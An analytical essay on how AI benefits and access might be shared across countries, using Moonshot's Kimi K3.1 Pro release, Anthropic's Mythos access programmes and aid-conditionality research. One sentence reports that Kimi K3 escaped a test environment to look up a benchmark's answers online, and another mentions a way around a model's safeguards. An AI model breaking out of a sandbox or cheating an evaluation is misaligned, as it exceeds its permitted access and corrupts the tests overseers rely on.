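The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public version, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

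Moonshot then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in a controlled environment, with three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

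Removing attack material from the training data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the new model would otherwise have beaten its predecessor by 57 points, and the removal reduced that gain by only a sixth. A model that learns to write code probably also learns much of the skill needed to break it, so removing attack material isn't enough on its own.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

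Attackers could already download a DeepSeek model that did better on the test, which supports Moonshot's defence. K3.1 Pro may have added little danger by itself. But every developer can make this argument about its own release, and a limit based on the best closed models rises whenever they improve. If closed models could one day help someone design a pathogen, the same principle would allow the release of an open model that could do so a few months later.

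AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well in three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a June model from Anthropic. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI also warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards. In August the earlier Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin notes, and nobody can recall an open model after such an incident.

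Computing power still limits who can run these models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro uses the same base. At half a byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, slightly more than Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility. A criminal could rent that many chips, but the cloud company could check its customers and report suspicious ones.

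China may also tighten its rules. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software, and restricting AI tools that search for flaws, Baptista reports. Such rules would be easier to apply to a dedicated hacking tool than to a general model that is good at hacking.

### Who could use Anthropic's models

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with 11 named partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and some of the world's richest companies were among the first to benefit.

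By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. The new partners included a few Indian organisations, whose names were not public, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favouring organisations whose failure would affect the most people is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it gives low priority to the payment system of a country of 10 million people.

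The European Union had to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and European Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco in late May to do so, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two sides began to discuss how to keep the model secure. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the Commission and ENISA said publicly only that they welcomed the progress.

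On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern involved a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find.

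Some early users, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (The Business Times, 2026) reports. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (AFP, 2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September. In October Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, and security professionals can apply.

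Like the export bans on vaccines during COVID-19, the June order showed how quickly a government can overrule a company's promise to foreign users.

### What it costs to withhold a defensive tool

Countries without access to the best defensive models run much the same software as everyone else, and attackers will soon catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than five months after the American order. Only defenders who had access in April got a head start, which lasted several months. For defenders without access, the publication of K3.1 Pro was partly good news, because it gave them a capable tool that no foreign government could switch off.

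Defenders can benefit without using the model. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, a hospital in Kenya can install the repair. This is one of the safest forms of benefit sharing, since it spreads the repair and keeps the model private. But it doesn't help with software that a hospital or ministry wrote for itself, and attackers can study the repair to learn where to look on machines that nobody has updated.

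Withholding a model may also encourage other countries to build their own. Two days after the order, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls for South Korea to develop its own model and use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (Computer Weekly, 2026) described similar worries about Britain's reliance on American technology. If such countries reached the frontier, the restriction would have added competitors to the race, which opponents of sharing want to avoid.

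So far the evidence for this effect is mostly calls for action. South Korea already had a national project to build a model, so the order may have strengthened the case for it but didn't start it. A country can also turn to another supplier. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about a similar model while it was still seeking access to Mythos. Competition makes it harder for any one supplier to keep a capability scarce.

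Withholding a model makes most sense when defenders can use the extra time. A delay of a few months can be valuable if the companies that maintain common software use it to fix vulnerabilities. The case for wider monitored access grows stronger as attackers gain similar capabilities. Biological risks may justify much longer restrictions, because protecting a population from a new pathogen can take many months, while an engineer can install a software fix in an afternoon.

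### The Oxford Martin framework

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile access with safety by defining benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, sets out three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building countries' capacity to use it, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

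Adan and colleagues include non-proliferation in their plan for sharing AI's benefits, so a scheme has to meet both aims from the start. Many other proposals treat non-proliferation as a limit that someone else will impose. Sharing cash or medicines meets both aims fairly easily. Openly releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking transfers a lot of technology but does badly on non-proliferation. Monitored access is safer but does less to make recipients independent.

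The framework also sets out what countries in the Global Majority, meaning mainly Africa, Asia and Latin America, need before they can use AI well. In cybersecurity, a list of software flaws is little help to a ministry that has nobody to fix them. Training engineers could therefore improve safety as much as access to a better model would, though some of that training would also help attackers.

Making safety part of the definition leaves open who decides what is dangerous. In June the American government decided alone, and ENISA lost its access. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. An access agreement could specify what would justify a suspension, how long it could last and how the recipient could appeal. The provider could still switch off a dangerous model, and the recipient would have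 less reason to fear losing access over an unrelated dispute.

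## Whether sharing should depend on safety commitments

An agreement on access to a powerful model can list the safety rules a country must follow. Whether money, medicines and computing power should also come with such rules depends partly on why they are shared. If they are payment for cooperation, they should go mainly to countries that could cause trouble, and stop if those countries refuse to cooperate. A share that people are owed should instead go first to the poorest, without requiring them to promise anything in return.

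Offering benefits in exchange for safety commitments can also reward the wrong behaviour. A reluctant government can hold out for benefits, while one that would have signed a safety agreement anyway needs no incentive. A country with no large data centres might even gain by starting to build one. Sharing on grounds of justice avoids this problem.

### Grounds for an unconditional share

AI models draw on mathematics, science and writing that people have built up over centuries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that anyone who profits from this shared inheritance should give something back. They add that miners, teachers and taxpayers around the world support the industry today, and that ordinary wages and prices may not compensate them fairly. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, complain that even the word "benefits" seems to obscure how much of the profit comes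 from extraction.

The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who passively benefit from a public good don't usually have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers aren't passive, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This is a good answer to Nozick, but it doesn't settle how much each person should get. If people were paid according to their contribution, those in rich countries who wrote much of the internet's text would receive more than a farmer on a remote island. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that large contributors may deserve more, and defend the farmer's share partly by arguing that nobody can measure each person's contribution. Their argument supports giving everyone something without requiring a promise in return, because people have already contributed, but it doesn't put the poorest first.

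Another argument is that developers owe people compensation for the risks they impose on them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, its developers expose her to that danger without her consent, so fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well. She has to be compensated for the risk itself because nobody could compensate her after the disaster.

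The risk may be large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts' combined estimates put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5 percent for every kind and above 10 percent for five of them. The study acknowledges that biases may have inflated these figures, but the expected loss would be enormous even if the risk were much smaller. If a life is valued at only $100,000, a 1 percent risk of death amounts to an expected loss of $1,000 per person, or about $8 trillion worldwide.

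Unlike a flat payment, a payment based on the risk a developer created would give it a strong reason to reduce that risk, so justice and safety would support the same policy. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the risks they create without rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others could discourage useful work. Paying people also doesn't mean they have consented to the risk, and the girl's family might prefer that nobody took it at all.

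This argument does allow one kind of condition, based on the risk a country itself creates. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes the legal scholar George Fletcher's theory that people should be liable for harm when they impose far more risk on the victim than the victim's own activities create. By this reasoning, the United States and China owe compensation to Azerbaijan but much less to each other, because each endangers the other. A country that let a reckless developer work on its territory would also weaken its claim to compensation.

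Sharing according to need gives the poorest people priority. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights says everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when states fail to meet basic needs, the duty can pass to whoever can help, including technology companies. They accept that AI isn't yet necessary for most basic rights, and that a claim based on need ends once the need is met. A village without clean water probably needs pipes more than AI, so the argument often supports giving cash more than sharing AI. They reply that technology can get around obstacles that hold up other kinds of aid, as mobile phones have in some poor countries.

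Claims based on need are also the hardest to combine with conditions, because the people in need don't sign the agreement. If a minister rejects inspections of a data centre, withholding medicine punishes a sick child who had no part in the decision.

Meeting such needs could eventually cost very little compared with what AI produces. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare. Such an economy would have to be more than 50 times the size of today's. They argue that in an extreme case, it might matter little whether a very rich state gave away 0.1 percent or 10 percent, as long as it gave something.

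Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its people's values, needs and interests, without undue outside control. Training engineers could build this capacity, while a subscription that a foreign company can cancel might not. They cite a United Nations count of 118 countries that had no part in any of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance. A safety condition based on such initiatives would require most governments to obey rules they didn't help write. But self-determination doesn't entitle a country to endanger others, so it is a stronger argument for giving countries a say in the rules than for exempting them.

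Developers could still earn more than everyone else under these arguments, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only a claim to all the benefits. They contrast the Chamberlens' secret forceps with the three-point seat belt, which the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959 and Volvo let other manufacturers use free of charge. Volvo could safely share the seat belt without conditions because a rival's safer car endangers nobody. Sharing a model that could help design a pathogen could endanger people, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept restrictions on dangerous knowledge, provided that people benefit in another way, such as through finished tools or services. If they are right, a country may be owed a new vaccine but not the model that designed it.

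### What conditions can achieve

Suppose joining a safety agreement costs a country 3 units a year, in inspections and slower development, and brings it 2 in added safety. Without any sharing, it loses 1 by joining. An unconditional gift of 5 doesn't change its decision, because it would have 5 outside the agreement and 4 inside. If only members receive the 5, the country would have 4 inside and nothing outside, so it gains by joining.

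The country also has to believe the promise. If it thinks the giver will pay with probability *p*, joining is worth 5*p* − 1, so it gains by joining when *p* is above 0.2. This threshold is low because the payment is five times the net cost of joining. If the payment were 2, *p* would have to be above 0.5.

It must also expect to lose the money if it refuses. It gains by joining only if membership raises its chance of being paid by more than 20 percentage points. If it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the giver will pay outsiders anyway, it must be more than 90 percent sure of being paid as a member.

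This kind of leverage is the main reason for attaching conditions. *Sharing the AI Windfall* takes the idea from O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, but also considers using benefits to secure America's lead in AI, which shows how easily a government could use the same leverage for something other than safety.

Conditions can also let the supplier check how recipients use what they receive. A government that wants 100,000 chips can agree in advance to report large training runs and admit inspectors. The supplier would struggle to get these commitments after an unconditional gift. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?* lists this kind of accountability separately from changing a government's policies. It also warns that conditions create extra work, especially for the recipient, and can make aid less predictable.

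Fairness is also an argument for conditions. With an unconditional gift, a member has 4 and an outsider has 5, and the outsider may also be safer because of the member's restraint. A country that accepts the burden of caution shouldn't end up with less than one that leaves it to others. Giving members 1 more than outsiders would remove this disadvantage.

### When an offer becomes coercion

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing could become coercive. A powerful state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise spread through the market, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. It could also share a model generously, wait until the recipient's public services relied on it, then threaten to withdraw it.

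To add the first case to the example, suppose the country already buys chips worth 4 a year to it after paying for them, and the supplier now bans sales to countries outside the safety agreement. If the country joins, it gets the 4 back but loses 1, leaving it with 3. If it refuses, it has nothing. It will therefore join, but end up with less than the 4 it had before the ban. A genuine offer leaves a country no worse off if it refuses, but the ban makes this country worse off whether or not it joins. That makes the ban a penalty rather than a benefit, though it might still be justified if the chips were dangerous in the wrong hands.

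This test works only if the country wasn't already entitled to the benefit. If it was owed the 5, withholding it until the country signs is like withholding wages until staff accept a new contract. So people who disagree about whether a condition is coercive may disagree about what countries are owed, as governments still do over the nuclear treaty's promise of peaceful technology.

The purpose of a condition also matters. According to Dennis and colleagues, many technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism had restrictive intellectual property clauses that made it harder for recipients to adapt green technology to local needs. Requiring a country to keep its chips secure protects everyone, while requiring it to use only the supplier's cloud service mainly protects the supplier's business.

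Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that "sharing" may recreate dependence. They see sharing as a contest for influence between the United States and China, which leaves other countries choosing between two suppliers. Suppose the country in the example gives up a domestic AI system worth 2 when it joins, because the shared one is better. If the giver breaks its promise, the country has lost its old system and still bears the net cost of membership. For joining to be worthwhile, it would now have to believe the giver is at least 43 percent likely to keep its word, instead of 20 percent.

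Aid can create dependence even if the recipient meets every condition. In *Aid, Interrupted*, Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026) study what followed in Africa when the US Agency for International Development abruptly suspended its work in January 2025. They treat the suspension as a donor-side shock that recipients hadn't anticipated. Making aid unconditional does not protect recipients from such a suspension.

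Wiaterek and Snoeij propose that countries in the Global Majority find and use their bargaining power. They suggest that India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand access to the best models and the means to develop such systems locally. This would make India less dependent, but the means to build frontier AI are among the riskiest things to share.

### What research on foreign aid has found

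Donors have attached conditions to aid for decades and have often failed to enforce them. *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done* (Svensson, 2003) examined about 200 programmes that offered governments money for economic reform. The data supported Svensson's suspicion that donors paid whether or not the reforms happened. Aid agencies treated spending their budgets as a goal in itself, so withholding money gained them nothing. In terms of the example, recipients could reasonably expect to receive the 5 either way.

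Politics weakens enforcement too. *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions* (Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry, 2024) reports broad agreement among researchers that donors rarely withdraw aid, and are less willing to when the recipient matters to them politically or economically. Chatham House similarly finds that conditions have more to do with the lender's politics than with a project's likely results. If governments enforced AI safety rules in the same way, they would excuse their most important partners, which are often the countries best able to build dangerous systems.

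Suspending aid has sometimes worked. In the early 1990s donors stopped financial aid to Kenya and Malawi, and within months both governments reluctantly accepted that they could no longer keep a monopoly on power. But when the European Union suspended aid to Ethiopia's government in January 2021 over the war in Tigray, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed did not change course. Cheeseman and colleagues note that a government can present a suspension as foreign interference to rally support at home, or turn to another donor. A government cut off from AI sharing could turn to China, whose main AI offers have come with no announced safety conditions.

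The most encouraging figures come from Mertens (2023), who estimates in *Three articles on international economic coercion* that suspending aid wins concessions 44 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for economic sanctions. The aid figure covers only suspensions that donors carried out, so it excludes recipients that gave way to a threat and the many breaches that donors ignored.

Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti (2026), in *Aid Sanctions and Hybrid Regimes*, studied 309 episodes of sanctions between 1990 and 2018. They found that suspending aid was at least as effective as economic sanctions against governments that mix democratic and authoritarian features. Wealthier countries withstood economic sanctions better, but wealth didn't seem to protect them from the loss of aid. A likely reason is that aid is harder to replace than trade. This is awkward for supporters of conditions because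 it suggests that aid provides leverage through the dependence that critics fear. A post on the development blog Devpolicy argues that this pressure disappears in the long term as governments find ways to cope.

Large rewards may work better than threats to withdraw small ones. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, cites evidence that the European Union is particularly effective at promoting democracy in Eastern Europe when it offers easier visas or membership talks. The closest equivalents in AI would be large numbers of advanced chips or access to the best models. The rewards most likely to persuade a government may therefore also be the most dangerous to share.

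Governments might accept AI safety rules more readily than democratic reform, since testing a model doesn't threaten a leader's hold on power. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, concludes that aid conditions can't produce lasting reform in an unwilling country, although aid has had some good effects on policy. Conditions on sharing AI should therefore work best with governments that have no strong objection to safety rules but don't want to pay for them.

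Svensson proposes that a donor commit a fixed total to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs, so that a country loses money by refusing to comply but none of the total goes unspent. If four countries could expect 5 each and one broke its commitments, the other three would get about 6.7 each, so they would have reason to object if the donor paid the fourth anyway. Svensson would have the countries compete, which suits economic reform better than AI safety, where the aim is for every country to succeed. An AI fund could instead keep the fixed total and pay every country that met a common standard. *Protecting human rights requires more than aid suspension* suggests writing the link between payment and performance into legal procedures, which could make it harder for a minister to excuse an ally.

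### A guaranteed minimum with more for members

Unconditional help might make a later conditional offer easier to believe. Suppose the country thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the giver is reliable, meaning it always keeps its promises. An unreliable giver would break its promise to members but would still deliver a small gift half the time. The country needs the chance that the giver is reliable to be at least 20 percent before it will join, so it refuses at first. If one small gift arrives as promised, its estimate rises to 18 percent. After a second gift, the estimate reaches 31 percent and the country will join.

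The gifts have to cost the giver something. If an unreliable giver would deliver a small gift nine times out of ten, it would take eight such gifts for the recipient's confidence that the giver is reliable to pass 20 percent. Gifts also show only that the giver pays, not that it would ever stop, so a country that has received several may decide that the money will keep coming whatever it does.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk help partly because it can build trust for larger schemes. It could then continue as a guaranteed minimum for everyone, with larger transfers and riskier kinds of access reserved for members of the safety agreement. If the minimum comes on top of the 5 for members, it doesn't affect the decision to join, because the country receives it either way. If both come out of the same 5, a higher minimum leaves less to reward joining:

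| Guaranteed to everyone | Extra for members | Belief in the promise needed to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Above 20% |
| 1 | 4 | Above 25% |
| 2 | 3 | Above 33% |
| 3 | 2 | Above 50% |
| 4 | 1 | Joining never pays |

Guaranteed payments can also build the trust that members need. The country in the example would be ready to join after two payments with a minimum of 1, or after three with a minimum of 2.

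Recent proposals, including the framework by Adan and colleagues, contain the parts of such a scheme. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) combines training and infrastructure for developing countries, AI development funds run through the United Nations and development banks, and "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data. Finished medicines, basic internet access and money for clinics could go to everyone, while large shipments of chips could go only to members.

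Some safety help should also be guaranteed, because withholding it would hurt the giver. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China, to prevent satellites from colliding. Sharing fixes for common software and warnings about dangerous models also protects the giver. For example, attackers can use a hospital's unfixed software to attack other countries.

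Governments could pay the minimum outside the safety agreement, starting at once. Helping the poor separately is close to what Posner and Weisbach advise on climate change, and it would keep disputes about justice from delaying the safety rules. But help that no treaty requires is easier to cut, and a donor could reduce the minimum to make membership look more attractive. An independent fund holding several years' money would make such cuts harder.

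A modest guaranteed minimum would do little to ease a race between leading developers, and a guarantee large enough to do so would leave much less for rewarding members. Those developers would probably need a separate agreement.

### Disagreements about values and about facts

Better evidence won't end some of these disagreements, because they are about values. People who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree about whether developers owe the world a share of its benefits, whether people should lose something they have a claim to because their government refuses to make safety commitments, or how to weigh guaranteed help for poor people now against a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

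Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers could study how large a payment it would take to change a government's policy, whether another supplier would replace any benefits it lost, and whether donors would stop paying after a breach. Research on aid partly answers these questions for conditions on elections and economic reform, but governments have hardly begun to attach safety conditions to AI, so there is little experience to study.

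The two sides could still move closer on policy, depending on the facts. Someone who thinks everyone is owed a share might accept conditions on advanced chips if unconditional sales made a catastrophe more likely, since a catastrophe would kill poor people too. Someone who cares only about safety might fund a guaranteed minimum if it made later promises believable. They would find it harder to agree about a very poor country that has no data centres and whose government rejects every safety rule. Its refusal endangers almost nobody, so winning its agreement would improve safety very little, but its people may have the strongest claim to help.
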